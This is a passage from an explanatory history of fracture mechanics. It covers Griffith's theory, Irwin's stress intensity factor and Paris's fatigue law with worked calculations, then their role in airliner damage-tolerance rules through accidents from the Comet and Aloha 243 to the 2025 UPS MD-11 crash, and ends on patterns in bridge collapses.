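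Take a plate of unit thickness with its edges held still, and a crack of length 2a running across the pull. The crack releases an energy of

πσ²a²/E

which is the energy that was stored in an ellipse of plate as long as the crack and twice as tall. The crack also has two faces, each of length 2a, so its surfaces require an energy of

4aγ

- σ is the stress in the plate far from the crack.
- E is the stiffness of the material, as in the footbridge formula.
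- γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of surface.

The energy released grows with the square of the crack's length, while the energy required grows only in proportion to it. A short crack is therefore stable and a long one is not. At the point of change, a small increase in a releases 2πσ²a/E for each unit of increase and requires 4γ. Setting these equal gives the breaking stress:

σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

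A crack four times as long halves the stress the plate can carry. The infinite stress at the tip no longer matters, because it doesn't appear in the rule.

For the glass in Griffith's experiments, E was 62 gigapascals and γ about 0.54 joules per square metre. If a is 1 millimetre, the breaking stress is

√(2 × 62,000,000,000 × 0.54 ÷ (π × 0.001))

or about 4.6 megapascals (MPa), which is 670 psi. Uncracked rods of the same glass broke at 24,900 psi, so a crack 2 millimetres long would leave the glass with less than a thirtieth of its strength.

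### The tests on glass

To test the formula, Griffith made thin glass bulbs and tubes, cracked them with a glass-cutter's diamond or a steel edge, heated them to relieve the stresses this had caused, and raised the pressure inside until they burst. The tubes had lengthwise cracks, so they were a miniature version of a cracked aircraft cabin. If the theory was right, the breaking stress multiplied by the square root of a would be the same for every crack. These are the results for the bulbs:

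| Crack length, 2a (inches) | Breaking stress (psi) | Stress × √a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 864 | 237 |
| 0.27 | 623 | 228 |
| 0.54 | 482 | 251 |
| 0.89 | 366 | 244 |

The longest crack was six times the length of the shortest, yet the last column varies by only about 10 per cent. The six tubes gave values between 229 and 245.

Griffith predicted a value of 266 from the stiffness and surface energy of the glass, only slightly above the average measurement of 239. But his formula contained an error, acknowledged in a note at the end of the paper. The correct formula predicts 133, as Paris points out in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, so the glass was about 1.8 times as strong as the theory predicted. The surface energy was also uncertain, because Griffith could measure it only at 745 °C and above and extrapolated to room temperature. The tests therefore supported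 the square-root relation well but the predicted constant only roughly.

The theory also suggested why ordinary glass is so weak. Estimates based on the forces between molecules put its strength at a million psi or more, about forty times the measured value. Griffith worked backwards from his formula and calculated that the ordinary rods must contain flaws about 0.0002 inches (5 thousandths of a millimetre) across. A very thin fibre has no room for flaws of that size and should be stronger. Fibres a thousandth of an inch thick broke at roughly 100,000 psi, and the thinnest, about an eighth as thick, broke at nearly 500,000 psi.

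Nobody had seen the flaws. According to Cotterell, the gap across a surface flaw in glass is only about a tenth of the wavelength of light, too narrow to see under a microscope. In 1933 Egon Orowan gave strong indirect evidence for them using mica, a mineral that splits into sheets. Whole sheets broke at 200 to 300 MPa when pulled. When Orowan gripped only the middle of the sheet, so that its cracked edges carried no load, it withstood more than 3,000 MPa.

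### Why engineers set the theory aside

Erdogan writes that engineers largely ignored Griffith's work until the early 1950s for two reasons. Breaking a structural metal takes far more energy than its surface energy, and the metal around a crack deforms permanently, which made a theory that assumed perfectly elastic material seem unrealistic. Paris recalls that people thought the analysis applied only to brittle materials such as glass.

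Griffith's formula greatly underestimates the length of crack that steel can tolerate. For steel with a surface energy of 1 joule per square metre and a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, it predicts that any crack longer than about 0.025 millimetres will spread at 100 megapascals, an ordinary working stress. Every steel bridge and ship has deeper scratches than that. An engineer who tried the formula on steel in 1925 would have had good reason to reject it.

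This explains why engineers didn't use Griffith's formula, but only partly explains why they neglected the idea behind it. The energy balance still holds if a crack needs a thousand times more energy to grow, as long as the engineer uses the larger value. Nobody published that modification for metals until the 1940s.

The difficulty of measuring cracks probably mattered less, and neither of Erdogan's reasons concerns it. It was a serious problem in glass, where the flaws were invisible, and it made the theory harder to prove. But in metals, the cracks that cause sudden failure are usually much larger, often centimetres long.

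Designers also had other rules that mostly worked. They compared stresses with the metal's strength, tested how much energy a notched bar absorbed when a hammer broke it, and used Wöhler's fatigue results. When a part broke anyway, investigators routinely blamed defective material, according to Erdogan. Cotterell writes that a crack in a riveted structure usually stopped at the edge of the plate it started in, so brittle steel rarely caused a catastrophe. Ordinary tests on small metal specimens also didn't show the effect of size clearly.

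The division between professions added to the delay, as it had with bridges and flutter. According to Paris, metallurgists investigated most broken structures but knew little about the mechanics of cracks, while engineers who studied mechanics learned almost nothing about fracture. As late as the 1960s, when Cotterell presented a paper at an Australian conference, one metallurgist criticized it mainly because its author was not a metallurgist.

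Griffith's own presentation may also have contributed. He told engineers that the 1920 paper's chief interest lay in the prospect of much stronger materials, and he ranked the errors in ordinary strength calculations second. Much of the rest dealt with how molecules might arrange themselves in solids and liquids. He never gave a formula for the fatigue of scratched metal, the problem he started from. Knott (2015), in *Phenomena of rupture and flow in solids*, calls Griffith's paper the one from which all attempts to quantify the fracture strength of real materials derive, but this would have been harder for a machine designer to see in the 1920s than it is now.

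Erdogan, Cotterell and Paris all spent their careers on fracture, so they may be inclined to blame the delay on other people's judgement. But the reason they stress most, that Griffith's theory suited glass better than metal, also fits the order of events, because engineers began to use the theory soon after researchers extended it to metals.

### The ships that broke in half

In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at its fitting-out dock. It was one of thousands of ships that American yards were building quickly by welding the plates instead of riveting them. By Erdogan's count, over 1,200 of the more than 4,500 welded cargo ships and tankers suffered brittle hull fractures, 233 of them catastrophic. Cotterell, who counts only the Liberty cargo ships, gives 145 lost or dangerously weakened and another 694 with major fractures that needed immediate repair.

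Welding joined the hull into one continuous piece of steel, with no plate edges to stop a crack from running right round the ship. Welding also left crack-like defects in the joints, and stresses as high as the steel's yield strength even when the hull carried no load. Structural steels of the time changed from ductile to brittle when they cooled below around 20 °C, and many ships spent most of their lives below that temperature.

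Griffith's theory did not solve this problem. Investigators treated the failures as a matter for metallurgists, and according to Cotterell, those who considered Griffith only pointed out that notches were important. The lasting solution was steel that stayed ductile at lower temperatures. But the ship failures led governments to fund research on fracture, and some of that research returned to Griffith's energy balance.

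It also led to larger tests. At the British Welding Research Association, A. A. Wells built a machine that could pull welded steel plates 3 feet square and an inch thick with a force of 600 tons. Some of the plates broke at low stress, and some cracked as they cooled, before anyone had pulled them. Small specimens could not have shown this, because they were too narrow to hold the full stresses left by welding.

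### Orowan and Irwin adapt the theory to metals

Orowan used X-rays to examine the broken faces of steel that seemed to have snapped without bending, and found a thin layer of permanently deformed metal beneath each face. In 1948 George Irwin, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, used these results to estimate how much energy the deformation had absorbed. For mild steel near freezing point, this energy, called the plastic work, was roughly two thousand times the surface energy, according to Cotterell. Irwin concluded that Griffith's formula would work for metals if the plastic work replaced the surface energy, and Orowan published the same idea a little later. *Fracture mechanics of micro samples* (2020) dates the theory's use in engineering from this change.

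With two thousand times the energy, the critical crack in the steel plate at 100 MPa is two thousand times longer, about 5 centimetres instead of 0.025 millimetres. That length is believable, and an inspector could find a crack that long.

The correction is valid only if the deformed zone at the crack tip is small compared with the crack. The rest of the plate then behaves elastically, so an engineer can calculate the energy released as if the whole plate did. In a tough, thin or heavily loaded part, the zone may be too large for this, and engineers later needed other methods for such cases.

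Griffith's idea spread slowly even among specialists. In 1953 Paris attended a symposium at Brown University where a US Navy captain, Wendel Roop, told the leading authorities on plasticity that ship fractures "had something to do with the energy available to drive the crack". Nobody responded when Roop asked for comments.

### Stress intensity

Irwin's next step, published in 1957, made the theory much easier to use. Wells, on a visit to Irwin's laboratory, had pointed out an existing mathematical method for finding the stress around a crack. With it, Irwin showed that the stress close to the tip of a crack in elastic material always follows the same pattern. At a short distance r straight ahead of the tip, the stress pulling the crack open is

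K/√(2πr)

Only the multiplier K, the stress intensity factor, differs from one crack to another. For a crack of length 2a in a wide plate,

K = σ√(πa)

and for other shapes engineers multiply this by a correction. K also equals √(EG), where G is the energy released for each unit area of new crack, so Irwin's rule and Griffith's are the same rule in different terms.

The formula still gives an infinite stress at the crack tip, where r is zero. In a real metal, a small zone there yields. But if two cracks in the same metal have the same K, the material around both zones is under the same stress, and the zones should behave alike. A crack with a = 25 millimetres at 100 MPa has the same K, 28 MPa√m, as one with a = 6.25 millimetres at 200 MPa. A plate breaks when K reaches a critical value, called the fracture toughness, which engineers can measure in a laboratory. An engineer who has broken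 a cracked plate in a testing machine can therefore predict the breaking point of a much larger structure made of the same sheet.

Engineers adopted stress intensity as the standard tool because it was easier to calculate with, though it needs separate rules to predict which way a crack will turn. *An assessment of phase field fracture* (2021) describes how computer methods have since revived Griffith's energy balance, which determines the crack's path without such rules.

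### Wells and the Comet

In 1955 Wells wrote a report for the British Welding Research Association on fast fracture in aluminium alloys, with particular reference to the Comet. Cotterell lists it among the first applications of the new theory, along with a paper by Irwin. (Cotterell misdates one of the accidents and places the crack at an astro-navigation window instead of an aerial opening.)

This kind of analysis tries to explain why a crack that has grown slowly for hundreds of flights suddenly runs the length of the cabin. In G-ALYR's tank test, most cracks were on the verge of running at about 6.5 inches. At the average stress along the cabin's sides, 97 MPa, a crack of that length in a flat sheet would have a stress intensity, K, of about 49 MPa√m. Counting the 16.6-inch window beside it as part of the crack raises K to about 93. The reinforcement around the window and the curve of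 the cabin also affect K, so for a real aircraft the correction for shape can matter as much as the basic formula.

### Paris's law

A fatigue crack grows while K is still well below the critical value, so neither Griffith's rule nor Irwin's gives its speed. Paul Paris began working on this problem after a summer job at Boeing in 1955, which he took straight after his master's degree. Boeing was developing the 707 airliner and asked him to study fracture so that its cabin would not fail as the Comet's had. Paris admits that he knew nothing about the subject. He read about 120 papers in the first weeks and found that only Irwin's made sense.

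The first result came from tests Paris had Boeing run on the 707's skin alloy, 2024, and the 7075 alloy used in a related tanker aircraft. For sheets of the same thickness, 2024 resisted fracture much better.

That same year, a Boeing engineer asked whether the energy balance could explain fatigue cracks, and Paris thought it could not. The answer changed in 1957, when Paris first saw Irwin's equations for the stress around a crack tip. If K describes the conditions at the tip, then two cracks whose K rises and falls by the same amount in each cycle should grow at the same speed, whatever their length and whatever the load. The usual form of the law is

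da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

- da/dN is the growth of the crack in each load cycle.
- ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in the cycle.
- C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material.

Other researchers had looked for such a rule. N. E. Frost had concluded that growth depended on the cube of the stress times the crack length. Paris's law with m = 3 also uses the cube of the stress, but multiplies it by the crack length to the power 1.5. A. J. McEvilly found the first successful correlation, using a different and more awkward measure. Paris, Tada and Donald (1999), in *Service load fatigue damage*, say that McEvilly has had too little credit for it.

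Paris had no equipment to test the idea. By 1959, data were available from three independent sources on two aluminium alloys, covering crack growth rates from a ten-millionth to a hundredth of an inch per cycle, and they fitted the idea. Three leading journals rejected the paper. It came out in January 1961, according to the University of Washington's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021). Paris and colleagues add that in the late 1960s an outside panel reviewing research for an American supersonic airliner dismissed the method, saying "it simply won't work". Boeing's own engineering managers had supported the work from early on.

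The critics' doubt was reasonable, because fatigue cracks grow when metal at the tip deforms permanently back and forth, and K comes from a theory in which nothing deforms permanently. Paris answers that the loads in fatigue are lower than those that break a part at once, and that the zone of back-and-forth deformation is only about a quarter the size of the zone formed by a single pull. The elastic theory should therefore work better for fatigue than for sudden fracture. Most of this story comes from Paris, who had an obvious interest in it, and the journals' own account of why they rejected the paper might be more convincing.

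### How long a crack takes to grow

Suppose a plate has a crack with a half-length a of 1 millimetre, and each load cycle raises the stress from zero to 100 MPa. Let m be 3 and C be 10⁻¹⁰, with a in metres and K in MPa√m.

1. At the start, ΔK is 100 × √(π × 0.001), or 5.6. The crack grows by 10⁻¹⁰ × 5.6³ metres in a cycle, which is about 18 millionths of a millimetre.
2. When a reaches 25 millimetres, ΔK is 28 and the crack grows 125 times as fast.
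3. The speed changes all the way, so the number of cycles comes from adding up the time spent at each length. For m = 3 the sum is

N = 2/(C·Δσ³·π^1.5) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

where Δσ is the stress range, a₀ is the starting half-length and a₁ the final one. The first part equals about 3,590.

| Growth in a (mm) | Load cycles |
|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | about 91,000 |
| 5 to 25 | about 28,000 |
| 25 to 50 | about 6,700 |

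The crack takes more than two-thirds of its growth time from 1 to 25 millimetres just to reach 5 millimetres. The starting length therefore matters far more than the final one, and a metal that could tolerate a crack twice as long would last only 7 per cent longer. Stress matters even more, since doubling the stress range divides every figure in the table by eight.

The law is only a fit to measurements, and it fails at both low and high ΔK. In 1965 B. Lindner, a student at Lehigh University, measured very slow cracks and found a level of ΔK below which they seemed to stop. Starting the calculation with a crack of a tenth of a millimetre would give about 336,000 cycles, but ΔK would be too low for the result to mean much. Near the fracture toughness, cracks grow faster than the law predicts.

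Real loads also vary from cycle to cycle, and one heavy load can slow a crack's growth for some time afterwards. Wolf Elber partly explained this in the late 1960s when he found that the faces of a fatigue crack can press together while the part is still under tension, so that only some of each load cycle contributes to the crack's growth. Paris and colleagues wrote in 1999 that engineers still lacked a fully satisfactory way to add up the damage from varied loads.

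### Could Griffith's theory have saved the Comet?

Griffith's theory, as published, would have been useless to de Havilland. For an aluminium alloy with a stiffness of 70 gigapascals and an assumed surface energy of 1 joule per square metre, the formula predicts that any crack longer than about a hundredth of a millimetre will spread uncontrollably at the average stress along the Comet's sides. Withey estimated that the flaw in the Elba aircraft was ten times that size. By this calculation, the Comet's cabin and those of all other pressurised airliners should have burst the first time they were pressurised.

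Griffith's findings on fatigue would probably have reassured de Havilland's designers. He found that small scratches weaken metal under repeated loads much less than one would expect from the peak stress, and that the safe range of stress may be several times the range that makes the metal in a scratch yield. The designers already gave too little weight to the peak stress at the corners of the Comet's windows, and they could have found support for this in the paper.

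Irwin's correction for metals appeared in 1948, a year before the Comet first flew. With it and a measured toughness, an engineer could have estimated how long a crack could grow before the cabin failed. That might have led engineers to ask whether a crack could reach that length between inspections. But to answer that, they needed to know how fast cracks grow, and Paris's law for predicting this came nine years after the Comet entered service. When Withey later calculated the life of the Elba aircraft, he also needed such a law, and he already knew how long the aircraft had lasted.

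The theory could have developed sooner. Griffith's experiment on cracked glass tubes would have worked on wide sheets of metal, and someone who tried it in the 1920s could have measured the missing energy directly, without X-rays. De Havilland might then have known from the start how long a crack had to be to burst the cabin. The company would still have needed to load a cabin repeatedly to find out how many flights a crack took to grow that long.

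## How did airliners come to tolerate cracks?

An aircraft can fly safely with a crack in it if mechanics find the crack before it grows long enough to break a part. Designers in the early 1950s could not calculate how long that would take, so they tried to retire each part before it cracked. By 1978, in large part because of crashes, American rules required designers to assume that parts would crack and to work out when inspectors should look for the cracks.

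### One panel, three methods

Suppose a panel of cabin skin carries a stress of 100 MPa on every flight and spans several frames spaced 20 inches apart.

In safe-life design, the airline retires a panel before anyone expects it to crack. If a test panel cracks after 90,000 flights, and panel lives vary by a factor of nine, as the Comet court believed, the weakest panel in the fleet might last only 10,000. The airline then has to retire every panel at 10,000 flights, although most would have lasted several times longer. The FAA describes the Comet's target of 10,000 flights as a safe life. Wanhill and colleagues write that the method could not guarantee safety unless airlines replaced major parts uneconomically early.

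The safe-life method also relies on every part being as good as the one tested. In 1990 an Australian Macchi jet trainer lost a wing after about 70 per cent of its supposed safe life, because someone had drilled a bolt hole too deep. Engineers took other wings apart, found cracks at normally made holes too, and halved the safe life. Designers still use the method for landing gear.

In fail-safe design, a panel may crack, but the surrounding structure must carry the load until someone finds the crack. Engineers call the load that a damaged structure can still carry its residual strength. By Irwin's stress intensity formula, a plain sheet with a fracture toughness of 100 MPa√m breaks at 250 MPa with a 4-inch crack and at 79 MPa with a 40-inch crack. At a working stress of 100 MPa, the sheet would have a wide margin with the 4-inch crack but would burst long before a crack reached 40 inches.

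Designers can raise the residual strength with crack stoppers, which are metal straps fixed to the skin across the likely path of a crack. A strap takes some of the load and holds the crack's faces together, which lowers the stress intensity at the crack's tip. In this panel, the straps would have to lower that intensity by at least a fifth for the skin to survive a 40-inch crack. Designers can also provide multiple load paths, for example by using three equal members side by side where one would be strong enough. If one breaks, the other two each carry 50 per cent more.

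Swift's 1987 analysis, reported by Wanhill and colleagues, found that even without such straps, the Comet's cabin could have survived a crack two frame spacings long if it ran midway between the notches cut in the frames. The cabin could not survive a crack along the line of the notches, and the Elba crack probably started beside a notch. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, had alternative load paths and features to stop or turn a crack. The FAA notes that such designs are often heavier or more complicated.

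In damage-tolerant design, engineers keep the straps and spare load paths but also assume that the panel has a crack from the start. They calculate how fast the crack will grow and schedule inspections to find it in time. The panel can stay in service well beyond 10,000 flights, but its safety now depends on the inspections.

### Setting an inspection interval

In the earlier example of Paris's law, a crack in a thick part takes 28,000 flights to grow from a half-length of 5 millimetres, which inspectors can just detect, to 25 millimetres, when the part breaks. Dividing by a safety factor of two gives an inspection every 14,000 flights, so inspectors have two chances to find the crack before the part breaks.

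If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of missing the crack, and the two are independent, both will miss it once in a hundred times. The risk rises quickly when inspections are less reliable:

| Chance that one inspection misses | Missed every time, inspecting every 14,000 flights | Missed every time, inspecting every 7,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |

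If 50 aircraft in a fleet develop such a crack and are inspected every 14,000 flights, there would be an average of 0.5 failures if each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of missing the crack. The average would rise to 4.5 if that chance is 30 per cent.

Real inspections are unlikely to do as well as the table suggests. The crack grows slowly at first, so after 14,000 flights its half-length is still only 9.5 millimetres. At the first inspection, inspectors are therefore always looking for a small crack, which they are more likely to miss. If they could find nothing shorter than 10 millimetres, they would have only about 13,200 flights to find the crack, and about 6 per cent of cracks would break the part before any inspection could detect them.

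Repeated misses of the same crack may not be independent. An inspector who can't see behind a fitting will miss the same crack next time, and so will a colleague. If 5 per cent of cracks start where the chosen method can't find them, using it more often will never bring the chance of missing a crack below 5 per cent.

Errors in the estimated stress also matter. If the real stress is 10 per cent higher than the engineers think, the growth time falls from 28,000 flights to about 21,000. Half of the cracks then get only one inspection. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of missing a crack, the overall risk of missing one rises from 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

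### Three failures and the rules that followed

| Aircraft | Use before failure | Assumption that failed | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-111, 1969 | 107 flight hours | Factory inspection would catch a dangerous flaw | 1974 US Air Force specification: assume flaws in new parts |
| Boeing 707 at Lusaka, 1977 | 47,621 hours, 16,723 landings | Spare members would hold until someone noticed the damage | 1978 US damage tolerance amendment; extra inspections for older aircraft |
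| Aloha Airlines 243, 1988 | 35,496 hours, 89,680 flights | A torn skin would flap open safely | 1998 US amendment on fatigue test evidence; 2010 US rule on widespread fatigue damage |

The F-111 was an American bomber with wings that swung backwards for high-speed flight. On 22 December 1969, one lost its left wing while pulling out of a dive on a training flight, at less than half the load it was designed for. The steel fitting on which the wing pivoted had contained a flaw 23.4 millimetres long and 5.9 millimetres deep since manufacture, and every inspection had missed it. The flaw grew only slightly in service before the fitting snapped.

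The Air Force kept the other F-111s flying with a proof test, in which engineers loaded the whole aircraft at −40 °C. A part that survives the test can't contain a crack above a certain length, and the cold lowers that limit by making steel less tough. If the test stress is 1.5 times the working stress and the cold reduces toughness by 30 per cent, the limit is (0.7/1.5)², or 22 per cent, of the length that would break the part in normal use. Engineers can then calculate when to repeat the test. By the same formula, a Comet cabin that passed its proof test at 1⅓P could still contain a crack 56 per cent as long as one that would burst it at P.

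The Air Force's 1974 specification required designers who relied on slow crack growth to assume a flaw of 1.27 millimetres at a hole in a new part. After a special inspection in service, they had to assume a crack reaching 6.35 millimetres beyond the fastener's head, because inspectors could miss a crack hidden under the head. The part had to survive two inspection periods with the assumed damage. Parts that nobody could inspect were acceptable if they would survive two design lifetimes with the flaw. Civil authorities were stricter and treated such parts as safe-life.

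The Lusaka accident exposed a weakness in fail-safe design. On 14 May 1977, a Dan-Air 707 freighter lost its right horizontal stabiliser, half of its tailplane, just before landing in Zambia. The stabiliser's rear spar consisted of separate members so that the others could carry the load if one broke. The designers expected any cracks to start at the lugs that attached the spar, but the crack that led to the accident started at a fastener hole in the upper member.

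The recommended inspection of the stabiliser took less than half an hour, which suggests that mechanics only looked at the outside. They could not have seen a partly broken upper member from there. They could have seen a complete break, but the rest of the spar failed before anyone could look. Boeing had also replaced much of the aluminium top skin with stainless steel to make the stabiliser stiffer, and the rules had not required a full fatigue test of the new version. A test after the accident reproduced the failure.

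In 1978 the FAA added damage tolerance to its design rules for airliners. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200* case history, manufacturers also had to use the same methods to draw up extra inspections for older types. But the programme for the 737 left out the thin cabin skin, because engineers expected a long crack to turn at the straps and open a flap of skin, releasing the air safely. They classed such damage as obvious and saw no need to inspect for it.

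### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 was levelling off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft with the other 94 people on board.

The roof had failed along a joint where one skin panel overlapped the next by about three inches. Boeing had designed the joint so that glue carried the pressure load, and had added three rows of rivets. On early 737s the glue often bonded poorly. Moisture got in, corrosion forced the panels apart, and the rivets had to carry the load. The countersinks for the rivet heads cut through the full thickness of the upper skin and left a sharp edge, like the one at the bolt hole in the roof of the Elba Comet.

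Cracks grew from many of these holes at once. Suppose the rivets are an inch apart and cracks have cut through half the metal between each pair. No crack is longer than half an inch, but the whole row has lost half its strength. When one of the remaining strips tears, its neighbours take on its load and may tear too. A row of hard-to-find cracks can therefore suddenly become one long crack. The straps that should have stopped such a crack had also come unglued.

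Aloha's maintenance made this worse. Pressurisation loads a cabin once per flight, and this aircraft's flights averaged only 24 minutes, so the 15,000 flight hours between Aloha's heaviest checks amounted to about 38,000 flights. Boeing's recommended interval was longer in hours, at 20,000, but Boeing had assumed about half as many flights per hour, so its interval amounted to only about 25,000 flights.

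The FAA later changed the rules to deal with widespread fatigue damage, meaning cracks in so many places that the structure no longer has its required residual strength. A 1998 amendment required full-scale test evidence that such damage would not occur within a new design's intended life. A November 2010 rule required manufacturers of large airliners to set a limit of validity, a number of flights or hours beyond which airlines may not operate the aircraft. Wanhill and colleagues describe this limit as, in effect, a safe life. Inspection works well for a single growing crack but is much less dependable when hundreds of small cracks may join between inspections.

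### Was Aloha an "epistemic accident"?

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist Downer (2010) argues that some accidents are unavoidable because engineers have to rely on beliefs that may be wrong. Downer calls an accident "epistemic" if it results from a technical assumption that proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. This differs from the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several trivial faults happen to combine. The same combination is unlikely to recur, but a false belief about an aircraft's design can cause one crash after another until engineers correct it.

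The argument is that no test can copy every condition of service, so engineers use their existing theory to decide what to leave out. If the theory is wrong, they may leave out the condition that matters, and the results will then seem to confirm the theory. Boeing believed that the worst tears would come from broken engine blades, so it drove 15-inch blades through a pressurised cabin section, and the skin flapped open as expected. It also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, without major cracks. But that half-fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft had spent 19 years in warm, salty air.

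*Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect significant damage. Boeing had received reports of corrosion in the joints from 1970, and by 1987 airlines had found fatigue cracks in several of them. Boeing then recommended inspecting all the joints, but the FAA made this compulsory only for the pair where it thought cracks most likely, which did not include the joint that failed. Even in a joint that Aloha was supposed to have checked, investigators found cracks that the required method should have detected. One passenger had noticed a crack in the skin while boarding but told nobody.

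Downer replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards, when people know which ones mattered. Downer also thinks American accident reports tend to assign blame, and Aloha protested that it had complied with every FAA requirement. The FAA's own account partly supports Downer, since it describes several tests and a fleet record that had seemed to confirm that the skin would flap open safely.

But some experts understood the danger beforehand. Less than a year before the accident, Swift discussed the way many small cracks might join. Boeing also knew from the early 1970s that many joints had bad glue, so it had reason to doubt that a test on a well-glued section represented them. Downer makes a good case that Boeing's original belief was reasonable, but a weaker one that the accident was unavoidable. Careful inspection of the joints could have prevented it even if everyone had still believed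 that the skin would flap open safely.

*Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a NASA paper, by contrast treats the accident as strong justification for damage-tolerant design. That reading is generous, because although the aircraft survived enormous damage, the tear went far beyond the 40 inches or so that the design should have allowed. Wanhill and colleagues attribute the aircraft's survival to great good fortune.

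Downer's general point is more persuasive for new materials, because engineers have less experience with them to correct their beliefs. Carbon-fibre composites make up about half the structural weight of the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350. It is hard to predict how damage grows in composites, so engineers make the parts strong enough that it should not grow at all.

### The Louisville crash of 2025

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into an industrial area, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The engine hung from a pylon, which was joined to the wing behind the engine by two side-by-side lugs with a single steel bearing running through both.

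The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started at a groove inside the bearing's outer ring and covered about 75 per cent of the broken surface. Both lugs broke, and AIN (2025) reported that they had fatigue cracks as well. Boeing had known that the ring could break, but had concluded from its analysis that if one lug failed, the other would hold.

Two lugs that share a bearing are not fully independent, because a broken bearing can damage both. If the first lug breaks and the stress on the second doubles, a crack in the second will grow about eight times as fast under the version of Paris's law used earlier, leaving little time before it fails too. As at Lusaka, a spare member is useful only if someone finds the damage within that time.

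Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports ten earlier failures of these bearings. Airlines and repairers reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. In 2007 mechanics found a cracked lug beside a broken bearing on an MD-11 that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing told the FAA that the bearing's failure would not make the lug joint fail, and its analysis showed "practically no growth" in the crack. Boeing wrote to airlines in 2008 and 2011 recommending a new bearing without the groove, but did not mention damage to the lugs. An FAA adviser told the NTSB's hearing in May 2026 that news of the cracked lug never reached the FAA's safety process and might have changed the decision.

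In 2014 Boeing asked to postpone the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, relying on a calculated fatigue life, and the FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed had made about 21,000 flights, so under the old limit its lugs would have been due for inspection roughly 1,100 flights before the crash. Nobody has shown that the cracks were detectable by then.

Funk (2026) reports in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that UPS blames Boeing's assurance that a broken bearing did not endanger the aircraft. Boeing and FAA officials admitted at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. Louisville fits Downer's definition less well than Aloha does, because the cracked lug was direct evidence against the belief that the bearing could fail harmlessly, and Boeing had that evidence 18 years before the crash. Downer could fairly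 point out that important safety reports are hard to pick out, since Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 a year and only 50 to 100 of them lead to compulsory action.

After the crash, the FAA grounded the MD-11, and UPS found broken bearing rings on three of its 26 remaining aircraft. UPS retired the fleet. In May 2026 the FAA allowed other MD-11s to fly again with new bearings and more frequent inspections. The NTSB expected to publish its final report in late 2026 or early 2027.

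## Do failures beyond experience follow a pattern?

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, looked for a pattern in four collapses of metal bridges: the Dee in England in 1847, the Tay in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in Canada in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows. Sibly and his thesis adviser, A. C. Walker, then argued in a paper that much the same thing had happened each time. Early examples of a new type of bridge succeed. Designers then build longer or lighter ones by the same rules, forgetting that the rules were checked only within certain limits. Eventually an effect that hardly mattered in the early bridges becomes large enough to bring one down. Sibly and Walker called this "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", in a passage that Henry Petroski quotes in American Scientist (2004).

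### How well the bridges fit

The Dee Bridge fits the pattern well. *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* (Blockley, 1980) reports that it carried a railway on cast-iron girders spanning 98 feet, the longest of about 60 such bridges built since 1831. The formula for sizing the girders came from tests on almost perfectly straight beams no more than 10 feet long. The Dee girders were up to 3 inches out of straight, and they probably failed by twisting and bending sideways, a kind of buckling that engineers of the time did not expect. For a given cross-section, the bending moment that causes this buckling is inversely proportional to the beam's length, while the moment that breaks the beam stays the same. Short test beams therefore broke before they could buckle. The government inspector disliked the design but more or less admitted to passing it because so many similar bridges were standing.

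The Tay Bridge does not fit the pattern well. It was the longest bridge in the world overall, but Petroski concedes that none of its individual spans exceeded what engineers had already built. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, knew that wind mattered but allowed for barely a fifth of the force the wind may have reached on the night the bridge fell. The man in charge of inspection had found loose ties and broken bolts and had not told Bouch. Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, re-examined the surviving photographs and confirmed the original inquiry's criticism of the design and materials. Underestimating a load and maintaining a bridge poorly are ordinary errors that don't involve a new type of structural behaviour.

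The Quebec Bridge failure involved both a lack of evidence and a plain mistake. The main span of 1,800 feet was only about 5 per cent longer than those of Scotland's Forth Bridge, but its compression members were enormous, and engineers had little evidence about how to brace them. Blockley reports that changing from one column formula to another could alter the required bracing tenfold. The builders also failed to revise their estimate of the span's weight after lengthening it from 1,600 feet, so the stresses were 7 per cent higher than calculated. The specification allowed up to 24,000 psi in steel that stopped being elastic at about 28,000. The calculated margin was therefore 17 per cent, and the extra weight reduced it to about 9.

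Sibly's thesis also briefly discussed the Milford Haven (Cleddau) Bridge in Wales, a box girder bridge that fell during construction in 1970. Another box girder bridge, West Gate in Melbourne, fell during construction the same year. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, small imperfections and stresses left by welding made the thin steel plates of these hollow girders buckle. But at West Gate, where 35 workers died, the sequence began when two halves of a span did not line up. Workers put heavy weights on the steel to correct this, which caused a buckle, and then removed bolts to straighten it.

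Other surveys suggest that extrapolation is not the usual cause of structural failure. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) rated the importance of different causes in 23 major accidents and found that human error dominated. In the version of the ratings in Blockley's book, design error scores 15.5 out of 23, while new structural behaviour scores 6.5 and ranks eighth of 24 causes. The ratings are one person's judgement, made with hindsight, and cover only accidents that led to a published inquiry. *Failed Bridges* (Happy Pontist, 2010) reports that Joachim Scheer, who wrote a book on bridge failures, found hardly any that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Scheer blamed gross rashness as well as possibilities that nobody had considered, and the second of these causes supports Sibly and Walker.

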